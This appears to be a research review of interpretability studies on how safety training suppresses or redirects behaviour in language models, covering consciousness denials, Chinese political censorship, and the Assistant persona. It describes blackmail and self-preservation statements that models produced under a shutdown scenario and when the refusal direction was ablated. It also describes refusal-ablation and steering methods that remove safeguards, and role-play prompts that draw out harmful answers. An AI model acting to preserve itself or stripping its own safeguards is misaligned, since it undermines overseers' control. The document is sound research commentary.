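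The steered results look much like that. In the unmodified models, average ratings ranged from 1.88 for technology to 7.00 for humans. With the consciousness vector added, every category averaged between 6.82 and 7.54, so the models barely distinguished technology from humans. Gemma 2 9B's rating of humans dropped from 7.72 to 6.84, which suggests that the vector pulls ratings toward a standard answer of about 7 more than it raises them.

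The same pattern is clearer in the team's 13 questions on the supernatural, scored from 0 ("definitely does not exist") to 3 ("definitely does exist"). The unmodified models scored vampires 0.84 and hypnotism 1.82, with the other 11 items in between. Adding the reported changes to these starting scores puts all 13 items between 2.05 and 2.16 under steering. The steered models thus gave vampires, the Loch Ness monster, karma and hypnotism practically the same answer, "probably does exist". This convergence is hard to interpret as the recovery of a set of human beliefs.

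Ablating the refusal direction had a milder effect. The supernatural scores rose but still ranged from 1.35 for the Loch Ness monster to 2.00 for hypnotism. Arditi and colleagues' TruthfulQA results suggest that the same ablation makes models less likely to correct a false premise. A model that contradicts its questions less often would also rate a car's free will higher. The rise in self-attributed mind may partly reflect this tendency, and no test in the paper separates the two effects.

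Some of the team's other results count against simple yes-saying. The survey includes statements worded in opposite directions, such as "I'm always optimistic about my future" and "I hardly ever expect things to go my way". Agreeing with both would not raise a model's combined score for hope, yet the steered models' answers became more hopeful overall. One of the reasoning tests has true-or-false questions, where indiscriminate agreement should lower accuracy, and neither intervention changed accuracy on it significantly. But a tendency to agree that is too weak to override a clear fact in a story could still decide the answer to a vague question about the ocean. A direct check would be to ask the altered models about plainly false things that have nothing to do with minds.

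Kim and colleagues state in their abstract that the shifts do not impair Theory of Mind, the ability to work out what other people think. That holds for ablation, but steering lowered accuracy on one of the two Theory of Mind tests by 6.8 points from an average of 40.5%, a statistically significant drop.

### A rotation in Llama

The same paper contains one of the few direct comparisons of directions before and after training. The team computed a safety direction in the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B by contrasting refusals with compliant answers to the same harmful requests. They also computed a mind-attribution direction in both versions by contrasting answers that affirm a mind in robots, animals and other things with answers that deny one.

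Averaged over layers, the angle between the two directions widened from 100° in the base model to 110° in the instruct model. The angle between the safety and consciousness vectors widened from 94° to 100°, while the angle between safety and a Theory of Mind direction stayed at 86°. This is a rotation in the sense defined earlier, and the team's interpretation is that training led the model to represent mind attribution as if it were unsafe compliance.

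A ten-degree turn is modest but not trivial. At 100°, moving an activation 10 units toward attributing a mind also moves it 1.7 units away from safety. At 110°, the movement away from safety doubles to 3.4 units, though most of the activation's movement is still unrelated to safety. The March paper reports a larger turn, from 97° to 122°, but only for a single layer.

The rotation seems specific to minds, even though the questionnaire results may not be. A general tendency to agree could in principle also explain the rotation, since the compliant answers begin with "Sure" and the refusals with "I can't", while the two kinds of answer about minds begin with "I believe" and "I don't think". But for the rotation, the researchers ran a suitable control. They asked about physical properties of the same robots and animals, such as a robot's durability, and found no significant rotation.

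How the rotation affects behaviour is less clear. The team measured it only in Llama, saying they had no access to the pretrained Gemma models, though Maczan's study includes one. Llama rated itself 5.34 out of 10 for consciousness before any intervention, so the rotation evidently isn't enough to make a model deny being conscious. Nobody has yet measured the rotation in the models that deny consciousness most firmly.

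### A denial direction that usually fails

If the denials had a common mechanism, a single procedure for removing them should work in most models. Anna Marešová tested this in *The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The code and data are in *ungag*, a repository she publishes as anicka-net. The work is self-published, but it reports failures in unusual detail.

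Marešová ran each model twice on the same prompt, forcing a denial once and a non-denial once, and took the difference in activations as the denial direction. She then ablated that direction and asked the model how it felt after good, bad and neutral news. After reading about a cancer in remission, the unmodified Qwen 2.5 72B replied that it doesn't experience feelings. With the direction ablated, it described gratitude and relief at the same news, and sorrow at news of children trapped by flooding.

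The procedure worked in four models. Six others continued to deny feelings as before, and another four produced gibberish or nothing. Two models stopped denying feelings but gave the same answer whatever news they were given, and two had not denied feelings to begin with.

The article reports success in 4 of 16 models, although these categories add up to 18. Its total may leave out the two models that never denied feelings. The repository gives the figure as 4 of 18, but its results cover only 14 models and list five more as excluded. Depending on which total is used, the procedure succeeded in 22% to 29% of models.

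Of the four successes, only the standard Qwen 2.5 72B went from consistent denial to varied answers. Another was a version of the same model that other people had already modified to remove its refusals. That version and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had described their state as neutral before the intervention, so there was no denial to remove. The fourth, Yi 1.5 34B, had denied feelings in only two of four test conditions.

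Where the ablation worked, its effect was fairly specific. Marešová removed 80 random directions across four models, and none of them had the same effect. Yi refused 11 of 14 malicious requests after the denial direction was removed, compared with 10 of 14 before. So a model can stop denying feelings and still refuse harmful requests, even though Kim and colleagues found that removing refusal changes how other models describe themselves.

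Marešová interprets the denial as a gate that stops a model from reporting its internal state. The model's activations differ between good and bad news even when it gives the same denial to both. When she held the activations fixed along the axis that separates good news from bad, the varied answers disappeared, so those answers depend on the model's processing of the news. But a model writing a story about a character who hears the same news would also need to distinguish good from bad and write about relief or sorrow. We can't tell from the varied answers whether the model is describing itself or composing a fitting reply.

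Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for a hidden belief more directly. They asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models, with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, over a hundred questions about consciousness and experience. The models attributed consciousness to humans but denied having it themselves. The researchers then applied three kinds of classifier designed to detect what a model holds true, regardless of what it writes, and found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. Such classifiers can miss things, but the result counts against the view that training has merely covered up a model's conviction that it is conscious, and it fits redirection better.

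### Llama, Mistral and Gemma

*Three Mechanistically Distinct Classes of RLHF Alignment* (Alieksieienko, 2026), a self-published preprint, proposes that different model families hold back talk of inner experience in different ways. It compares the strength of a self-reference signal in base and instruct models, then uses steering to try to bring that talk back.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the signal fell to 11.6% of its strength in the base model, and steering lowered the model's denial score from 0.82 to 0.44. In Mistral 7B, the signal fell to 10.5%, but steering made the text incoherent and didn't bring back talk of experience. In two Gemma 2 models, the signal was 73% and 107% of its base-model strength, and steering had no effect in the larger one.

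These classes are tentative at best. The Llama steering test used 20 samples and the Mistral test used 10, too few to rule out a moderate effect in Mistral. Two of the three classes contain a single model, so each could reflect a peculiarity of that model rather than a class of alignment. The fall in the signal is also ambiguous, because Alieksieienko appears to have taken the self-reference direction from the base model. If training had rotated the concept, the instruct model would score low along the old direction even if it still represented the concept just as strongly.

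The contrast between Llama and Gemma doesn't rest on this preprint alone, though. Four studies have tried to weaken denials in some of the same models, each by a different route:

| Model | Kim and colleagues: refusal direction removed | Maczan: denial direction subtracted | Marešová: denial direction removed | Alieksieienko: self-reference steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Kim and colleagues) or 3.1 8B (the others) | Self-rated consciousness 5.34 → 6.29 | Denials 52% → 25% | Denials stop, same answer to all news | Denial score 0.82 → 0.44 |
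| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 → 0.15 | 75% → 65% | Empty output | No effect |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | not tested | 40% → 30% | Answers vary, but no denials before | not tested |

Steering reduced Llama's denials in every study but had little or no effect on Gemma 2 9B's. Maczan's Qwen result is weak evidence, because a random vector of the same length lowered that model's denials by 25 points, more than the denial direction did.

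Four different methods ranked the models in the same order, which is decent evidence that the models differ. It is weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms, because Gemma also began with the firmest denials. A rating of 0.00 can stay near zero even after a sizeable internal shift, just as a refusal rate near 100% can stay near 100%. The consciousness vector moved Gemma 2 9B from 0.00 to 5.98, so a vector chosen for its effect on such ratings can change the answer. Llama and Gemma might share a mechanism that Google's training made stronger, but that wouldn't easily explain why removing one direction left Llama fluent and Gemma 2 9B unable to write anything.

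### Self-preservation and the wording of the prompt

Statements about wanting to survive are closely related to statements about feelings. *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports that ablating the refusal direction in Gemma 3 27B raised the share of answers affirming self-preservation from 11.4% to 61.4%. Weakening a second direction, associated with the model's identity as an assistant, had a similar effect through a separate mechanism, so a model can have more than one mechanism suppressing the same kind of statement, as with refusal.

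A model's statements about survival can also differ from its behaviour. The same study derived a steering vector from the model's responses to Zen koans. Steering with this vector cut the blackmail rate by 46 percentage points in a scenario where the model faced shutdown and replacement, without acting through refusal or the self-preservation representation. Suppressing a model's talk of self-preservation therefore does not guarantee that it will behave safely in such a scenario.

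Prompts can change how a model describes itself without access to its activations. In *Large language models report subjective experience under self-referential processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used prompts that direct a model's attention to its own processing. According to Maczan, they argue that leading models then describe experiences differently from how they do in ordinary role-play. Šekrst writes that they also found that internal features linked to deception and role-play affect whether these reports appear. This connects the reports to the model's internal processing, but not necessarily to an experience.

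The ICML study found a similarly large effect from wording. An instruction about being present raised the rate at which leading models affirmed subjective experience from 0.8% to 43.2%. Training had evidently not erased such claims, since one instruction could bring them back. With that instruction in place, the effect of the rest of the prompt varied sharply between model families.

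## Political censorship: refusals give way to slanted answers

Political censorship in Chinese models is a useful test case because readers can distinguish accurate answers, answers that repeat the government's position, and refusals. Unlike a chat model's denial of feelings, what it writes about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 can be checked.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, used political censorship to study what training changes inside a model. He tested nine downloadable models with at most 9.4 billion parameters, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenBMB in China and Microsoft in the United States. He is the study's only author, and several of its headline claims are stronger than its figures support.

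### Detecting a topic and acting on it

Frank describes a fine-tuned model's behaviour in three stages. The model detects that a question touches a sensitive topic, routes that topic to a policy such as refusing, answering plainly or giving the official line, and then generates text that follows the policy. He thinks post-training mainly installs the routing and leaves the model's knowledge in place.

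He infers the routing stage rather than observing it. If an intervention changes the answer while the model still represents the topic, something between the representation and the answer must have changed, and he calls that routing. He grants that other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

High probe accuracy is easy to overrate as evidence that a model detects sensitive subjects. Frank wrote 24 prompts on sensitive subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and Xi Jinping, and paired each with a similar prompt on a subject that Chinese censors don't care about. Linear probes separated the two sets with 100% accuracy in all nine models. But probes in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B also scored 100% when separating food from technology, and even when he shuffled the labels at random.

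This is because 48 prompts are so few in a space of about 4,000 dimensions that a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of them. Similarly, a straight line can divide three points in a plane in any way, unless the points all lie on one line.

A fairer test is to train the probe on five topics and try it on the sixth. With shuffled labels, accuracy dropped to about 50%. With the true labels, it was between 94% and 100% in the eight models tested, at the best layer of each. Some of the held-out topics had only two prompts, so the exact figures mean little, but the models seem to represent political sensitivity as something more general than a list of topics. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which Frank uses as a Western control, scored 99%, so a model evidently doesn't need Chinese censorship training to recognise what Chinese censors would find sensitive.

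### The same questions, different answers

Although these models all detect the topic, they respond to it very differently. Human raters labelled 128 Chinese-language answers from four of them, and an answer could receive more than one label:

| Model | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Wrong facts | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 94% | 3% | 12% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 78% | 0% | 41% | 34% | 0% |
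| GLM-4 9B (Zhipu) | 0% | 88% | 3% | 0% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 9% | 34% | 59% | 19% | 0% |

Judging by the totals, each model answered only 16 prompts, once normally and once with an irrelevant direction ablated, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Still, the gap between Qwen2.5 and GLM-4, both from Chinese companies, is far too large to be due to chance.

Frank also had another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate how far each answer leaned toward the Communist Party's account, from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure propaganda. He calls this lean "narrative steering", which has nothing to do with activation steering. These are the results for three generations of Alibaba's models, again in Chinese:

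| Model | Released | Refusals (of 16 prompts) | Average slant when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose from 6% to 25% and then fell to 0%, a drop of four answers. His summary mentions only the fall, which he describes as happening over three generations while slant rose to the maximum. Gemini also tagged two of the larger Qwen3.5 model's answers, both short scripts, as resembling refusals. Slant was already at 4.33 in the oldest model, so slanted answers seem to have been the main form of control all along, with refusals a smaller addition that Alibaba later dropped.

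The rise from 4.33 to 5.00 depends on a single AI judge, Gemini. On a related task, Gemini labelled 43 of 96 answers evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14. Frank therefore treats the scores as rough rankings. The evidence for the slant itself is much stronger. Human raters found propaganda in nearly all of Qwen2.5's answers, and Gemini gave every model a score of about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings of 1970.

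Qwen3.5 would rank as the least censored model in its family on a safety test that counts only refusals. Frank considers this his most important finding, and it does not depend on the trend holding.

### Whether slant counts as redirection

A slanted answer could result from suppression as well as redirection, if training blocks enough of the alternatives. Suppose a base model answers a question about Tiananmen with a factual account 70% of the time, a vague but neutral sentence 25% of the time and the official line 5% of the time. If training blocks only the factual account, the other two answers keep their 5-to-1 ratio, and the official line rises to about 17%. For it to reach 94%, training must either favour the official line or block the neutral sentence as well. Blocking every answer but one has the same effect as training the model to give that answer, so in that case suppression and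 redirection barely differ.

Frank didn't measure how the Qwen base models answer these questions. Much of the Chinese-language text available for pretraining has been censored, so a base model might favour the official line in Chinese before any fine-tuning. That could explain part of the difference between languages, but not why Zhipu's GLM-Z1 refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese but gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English. The English answers show that fine-tuning hadn't erased the facts. It probably added the refusals, because a base model is unlikely to refuse in one language what it explains in another.

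Answers to questions that call for no forbidden content are better evidence of redirection. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation. The model wrote that the world sees China increasingly positively, and cited renewable energy, the Belt and Road infrastructure programme and poverty reduction. Pew Research Center polling finds that views of China are broadly negative, though improving. A filter for sensitive topics would be unlikely to act on this question, yet the answer is promotional. If the developers targeted a list of sensitive subjects in training, the effect has spread well beyond those subjects.

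China Media Project then began Qwen3's chain of thought with a line about remembering what fine-tuning had taught the model to say about China, followed by the start of a numbered list. Qwen3 completed the list with rules such as keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, Qwen3 wrote that the answer should be neutral and objective.

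Such a list isn't a record of the training, because the opening line implies that there are rules and a language model will complete it with plausible ones. The difference between countries is more informative, because only the country in the opening line changed. That difference also matches the slant in the model's ordinary answer. China Media Project says it is still testing the method.

*What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, a pseudonymous post by s314 about the next Qwen generation, also suggests redirection. It describes the model falling into "a different trained template: denial or propaganda", which would mean that redirection can lead to more than one kind of answer. The post is weak evidence, and readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News suspected that a language model had written it.

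### Removing the political direction

Frank computed a political direction as the difference between mean activations on sensitive and control prompts. He removed it from four models: Qwen3 8B, GLM-4 9B, Phi-4-mini and a 7B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, the kind of model in which Cyberey and Evans found "thought suppression". He reports that three of them then answered accurately, but Qwen3 made up false facts in 72% of its answers.

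The suppression view predicts accurate answers after ablation because ablation adds no new content, here as with refusal. But accurate answers don't count against redirection. The removed signal could have either blocked a factual answer or triggered a slanted one, and removing it would let the model answer accurately in both cases.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than the summary suggests. Human raters coded 32 answers given in the multi-model test before the political direction was removed and 32 given after. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, partly factual ones rose from 5 to 7, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4, changes small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

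There was also not much censorship to remove. The test used English prompts, and in English these three models had each refused only 2 to 5 of 48 sensitive questions. GLM-4 hardly slants its answers even in Chinese, and Phi is the Western control. Only the DeepSeek model had slanted its answers heavily, and it did so in Chinese. So the claim that three models "answered accurately" mostly describes what they were already doing. In a follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) states more carefully that the ablation changed how three of the four models responded.

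Qwen3 is a better test because it consistently refused to discuss Tiananmen. Removing the political direction stopped the refusals, but the model then wrote about Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and about Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao briefly invited criticism of the Party. Of 96 answers, only 1% were accurate, while 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date and 14% lost the topic. Frank puts the combined error figure at 72% and attributes all of it to wrong events and dates, but those two categories make up only 59%.

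He concludes that Qwen3 stores the facts about a sensitive event along the same direction as the signal to censor it, so that removing one removes the other. His method suggests a simpler explanation. He used the formula

h′ = h − α(h·v̂)v̂,

which is ordinary directional ablation when α is 1. Every value he tried on Qwen3 was larger than that. If an activation lies 3 units along v̂ and α is 3, the result is −6, twice as far out on the opposite side. The model may have confused Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor because its activations had ended up somewhere they never normally go.

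As a comparison, Frank subtracted a safety direction computed from harmful and harmless requests, which produced no wrong events. But the activations for questions about Chinese history may have only a small component along that direction, in which case the same α would have moved them much less. A fair control would move them equally far.

Frank may also have removed something narrower than political sensitivity. Removing a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts cut refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero. Removing a direction computed from eight topics together lowered Qwen3's refusals on a broader set only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. In the follow-up, Qwen3 refused nine of 120 prompts on 15 political topics, including all eight about Tiananmen. The successful ablation therefore shows that the model has a removable block on Tiananmen, but it provides little evidence about the slant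 in its answers on other topics.

### Whether the models share a mechanism

In models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft, the political direction and the safety direction were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05 (0 is exactly perpendicular). The same was true of Yi 1.5 9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI that Frank examined separately. The two directions should be similar if censorship and ordinary safety training worked through one general-purpose block. In GLM-4, the similarity was 0.93 in early layers but fell to about zero in late ones.

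He takes this to mean that most laboratories' models keep the two kinds of restriction separate, while Zhipu's GLM-4 partly reuses one for the other. But the GLM-4 result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. When he computed the model's political direction from a broader set, the similarity in the same early layer fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero. An earlier estimate for Yi had been just as misleading. It was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts and 0.06 with 120.

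The low values are more reliable, but they establish less. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a value of 0.05 shows only that the two directions have little in common, and they may still interact. Frank writes that removing the safety direction also removes political censorship in Qwen3, which would suggest a shared later step. But in his table, 35% of the answers after that removal are still refusals, 23% are evasive, and none are fully accurate.

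He also reports that political directions don't transfer between models. He tested this once, applying Qwen3's direction to GLM-4, and refusals went from 5 to 4 out of 48. He couldn't test it on the DeepSeek and Phi models because their vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Separately pretrained models have different coordinates, so the transfer would probably have failed even if both companies had trained their models to do the same thing.

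Yi is his example of a model that detects political topics but does nothing about them, because it never refused a political question in English and seldom did in Chinese. Such a model would be good evidence that detection and routing are separate. But he reports only refusal rates for Yi, and the rest of his study shows that a model can answer every question and still give slanted answers.

The best evidence that redirection differs between models therefore comes from their answers, not from the geometry. Qwen2.5 and GLM-4 both recognise the topic, but one repeats the Party's account while the other gives mostly accurate answers, even though the companies that made them work under the same government.

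### How far political censorship can stand for safety training

Frank intends his three stages to apply to any rule that a company trains into a model, from content moderation to legal compliance. Two other examples look somewhat similar on the surface. OpenAI's safe-completion training also replaced many refusals with reshaped answers, and Llama's instruct model answers partisan questions with a balanced list instead of declining them. In each case, a count of refusals would leave out most of what the training did.

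The triggers look different, though. The Chinese models that refuse do so because of the topic, even when the question is as neutral as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Phi-4-mini refuses only when the tone is provocative, for instance when a prompt calls Xi Jinping a dictator. Refusals of harmful requests depend instead on what the user could do with the answer.

The official account of Tibet or Xinjiang also appears in an enormous amount of text, so a model trained on that text needs to learn only when to repeat it. No comparable supply of ready-made answers exists for requests for help building a bomb. Slanted answers may therefore be much easier to train than good safe completions, and more common on political topics than in other domains.

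This kind of state-mandated censorship isn't widespread either. Frank compared how 46 commercial and open models treated sensitive Chinese topics and matching Western ones. With eight prompts per condition, the effect seemed widespread, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 showed a gap of 88 percentage points. With 32 prompts, that gap shrank to 9 points. Of the 38 models with usable results, only four still had gaps above 20 points: Baidu's ERNIE, Qwen3 8B, a model from Meituan and, unexpectedly, Amazon's Nova. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models showed no notable difference.

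Frank cites independent work that supports parts of the study. Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to nine models and also found more censorship in Chinese. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that political refusals in Qwen3 resist ordinary ablation. Neither group tested the routing account as a whole.

Frank's own follow-up comes closest to testing a second domain. He looked for the components that turn detection into refusal in Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B. In all three, a small component in the middle of the network helped to activate a larger group of later ones. Its exact location differed between models, as one would expect if training tends to build similar mechanisms from whatever components a model has available. However, he appears to have used political prompts for Qwen and harmful requests for the other two, so the comparison can't show that a single model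 handles both in the same way. It also covers only refusals, and he warns that flattery, privacy protection and bias reduction may be organised quite differently.

The one test of such a behaviour used only eight stereotyped and eight neutral prompts about gender. Frank found a direction that separated the two sets, but removing it didn't change what the model wrote. He suggests that the model detects stereotypes but has no concentrated routing attached to them. However, any two sets of sentences would have yielded a separating direction, and with so few prompts, the result is equally consistent with this one having nothing to do with stereotypes.

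## The assistant persona as a region that training moves models toward

This report has so far treated refusals, balanced political answers and denials of feeling as separate behaviours, each with its own directions and experiments. The most ambitious version of the redirection view attributes them all to one change, in which training moves a model toward a default character who is helpful, careful and rather formal. On this view, the model declines to explain how to build a bomb because that character would decline, and no separate mechanism is needed to block the answer.

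### Refusal as a character trait

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic treat each training example as evidence about who is speaking. To predict what an example will teach, they ask what sort of person would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should then make the Assistant more like that person, even on subjects the example didn't cover.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to speak as a careful character, who refuses 90% of harmful requests, or a reckless one, who refuses 10%. The careful character corrects 80% of false premises and the reckless one corrects 30%, so the model corrects 55%. By Bayes' rule, one refusal raises the probability of the careful character from 50% to 90%. The model then corrects 75% of false premises, although nobody trained it to correct them. A filter on harmful requests would have left that rate at 55%.

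There is good evidence that narrow training can change a model's behavior more broadly. Marks and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks and found that it then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. When the training prompts ask for insecure code outright, writing it is no longer a sign of bad character, and training on essentially the same code doesn't produce the wider change. But these experiments made models behave worse, and ordinary safety training could still work more narrowly.

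### Extracting the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character of three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) in their activations. They had each model play 275 roles, from lawyer and editor to ghost and oracle. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 answers for each role. Another language model judged how fully the model had adopted the role in each answer, and they averaged the activations over suitable answers to get a vector for the role. They also collected answers from the models behaving normally.

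The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants. The default answers lay almost at the professional end, while on the other leading components they lay nearer the middle. The Assistant Axis itself is a difference in means:

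a = mean(default answers) − mean(answers fully in a role).

In the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71.

The choice of vectors may partly explain why this component came first. One role could yield two vectors, one from answers fully in character and one from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. The 275 roles produced between 377 and 463 vectors, so at least a hundred roles in every model yielded two. A set with so many partly played roles will vary in how far the model has moved from the Assistant.

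To test whether the axis predates post-training, Lu and colleagues gave the instruct model's role-play answers to the Gemma 2 27B base model. The base model's activations had nearly the same principal components as the instruct model's. Since the base model was reading text that the instruct model had written, this shows only that it distinguishes the same characters. In a more direct test, the team added the axis from instruct models to the Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B base models while they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose.

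So the direction already represented something like a helpful human professional before post-training, and post-training probably added the association with being an AI. As with refusal, training seems to have built on a distinction the model learned in pretraining. But the axis is based on the difference between an instruct model's normal answers and its own role-play, so it shows where the default persona lies but not how far training moved it. To measure that movement, researchers would need to place base and instruct models' answers to the same questions on one axis.

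### Steering toward and away from the Assistant

When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally still says that Alibaba developed it. After Lu and colleagues steered it slightly away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama adopted human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma more often adopted nonhuman ones. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Weakening a similar direction in Gemma 3 27B also increased the claims of self-preservation described earlier.

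Steering toward the Assistant is more informative about suppression and redirection. The test used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of request came without a character. Steering substantially lowered the harmful share. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the model usually gave a harmless answer instead. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested vandalism without steering, but boycotts and reporting violations to regulators with it.

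Both are substantive answers, so the change counts as redirection under the earlier criterion. Researchers made this change to a trained model, but it shows that moving along this axis can make answers safer without triggering a refusal.

Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, called activation capping, which acts only when the model strays too far:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest permitted value along it. With τ = 2, an activation at 5 stays at 5, while one at 0.5 moves up to 2. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four ability tests.

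A model can also leave the default region without anyone trying to push it out. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted when the user described emotional distress or pressed them about their own awareness. In one such conversation, Qwen assured a user whose relatives were worried that the user was not losing touch with reality. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to its default character.

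However, a model's position on the axis only moderately predicts harmful behaviour. The team had Qwen answer one question in a role and then gave it a harmful request. The correlation between its position during the first answer and the rate of harmful second answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Harmfulness therefore depends on which character the model has moved to as well as how far it has moved. This fits the persona account but limits what a single axis can explain.

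### What the character may not explain

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that simulates characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, training might create a simple router that chooses which character to simulate.

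The persona account doesn't exclude suppression. Even on the operating-system view, Marks and colleagues allow that training could add a content filter on every character's words. They also imagine training a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate someone who knows the results and lies, or it might switch to a different speaker whose knowledge stops in 2020. Both could produce exactly the same answer.

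Behaviour outside conversations is a better test, because there the model isn't writing the Assistant's lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given a plain document that opened as instructions for making anthrax. A filter that covers all text would explain this, and so would "persona leakage", Marks and colleagues' term for the Assistant's traits affecting everything the model writes.

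In another test, the user's message said that a coin flip would assign a probability problem on heads and a harmful programming task on tails. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. This looks like a character's preference affecting the user's text, but a filter on whole continuations could have the same effect, because "tails" would usually lead to forbidden content.

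Post-training also adds some features that the base model lacks. Marks and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who found that these made up under 1% of the total in the models they studied. These features often concern refusal, false information or questions about the model's emotions, so they involve several of the behaviours that the persona account is supposed to explain. Marks and colleagues don't know whether they extend the Assistant character or belong to a separate mechanism.

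### What kind of shift training makes

If training moves a model toward a region, copying activations from the instruct model into the base model should transfer some of the new behaviour. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, one layer at a time. The test used 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences and measured how much more probable the model made the preferred answer than the other. Copying activations from the middle layers raised this margin most, while copying them from early or late layers had little effect.

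Chaudhury describes the instruct model's training inconsistently, mentioning supervised fine-tuning in the text but DPO in a figure caption. Meta used several rounds of both for Llama 3.1, so both labels may be incomplete, and the result can't be attributed to preference training alone.

Chaudhury also reports that four directions account for nearly the whole effect. A patch limited to them raised the margin by 161.6 on average, compared with 160.3 for the full patch. But these directions account for about 15% of the activations' variance according to the text, and 98.6% according to a table. The result shows that a small part of the activation produces most of the effect only if the lower figure is right. With the higher figure, the limited patch copied almost everything, so its success is unsurprising.

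The size of the effect is a further reason for caution. The margin is a difference between log-probabilities, so a gain of 160 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e¹⁶⁰, which is implausibly large for a change in preference. Activations recorded while the instruct model reads an answer may carry information about that answer's words, so inserting them could favour that answer whatever training had taught. This would also explain why activations from rejected answers had the opposite effect.

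Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, examined preference training more directly. They froze the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models and trained a small adapter that could change each model only by turning sparse autoencoder features up or down. The training data were general preferences between answers, with no particular focus on safety. They sorted the features into those related to alignment concepts, such as honesty and safety, and those related to style, such as lists and punctuation.

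| | Share of active features before | Change in share | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, alignment | 22.8% | −43.5% | about 13% |
| Gemma 2 2B, style | 19.4% | +154.8% | about 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, alignment | 19.2% | −54.2% | about 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, style | 11.7% | +256.5% | about 42% |

The suppression of alignment concepts is weaker than it looks, because a rise in one category's share automatically lowers the others. In the 2B model, the growth of style features alone would have reduced every other category by about 37%, which is most of the 43.5% fall in alignment features. In the 9B model, it would have reduced them by about 34%, so the adapter seems to have reduced alignment features somewhat beyond this effect.

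The rise in style features mattered more to the training objective than the changes to alignment features. When the researchers disabled the adapter's changes to alignment features in the 2B model, the training loss rose only from 2.58 to 2.63. Disabling the changes to style features raised it to 5.12, much of the way to the 6.99 measured without the adapter. In the 9B model, the loss rose by 0.21 for alignment features and 0.75 for style features. These results match Tam's finding that Llama's instruct model had acquired a formal, structured style, and such a change in style is a fairly shallow kind of redirection.

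But the adapter is an imperfect substitute for ordinary training. It lowered the 9B model's score on a school mathematics test from 76% to zero, whereas a fully fine-tuned version scored 78%.

### Whether a simple push is enough

The simplest way to move a model toward a region is to add the same vector to every activation, the translation described earlier. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on LessWrong, describes training such vectors for the base model of Qwen3 4B without changing its weights. Each of the 36 layers had one vector, or three in the better runs. The training text came from the conversations used to fine-tune Tülu 3.

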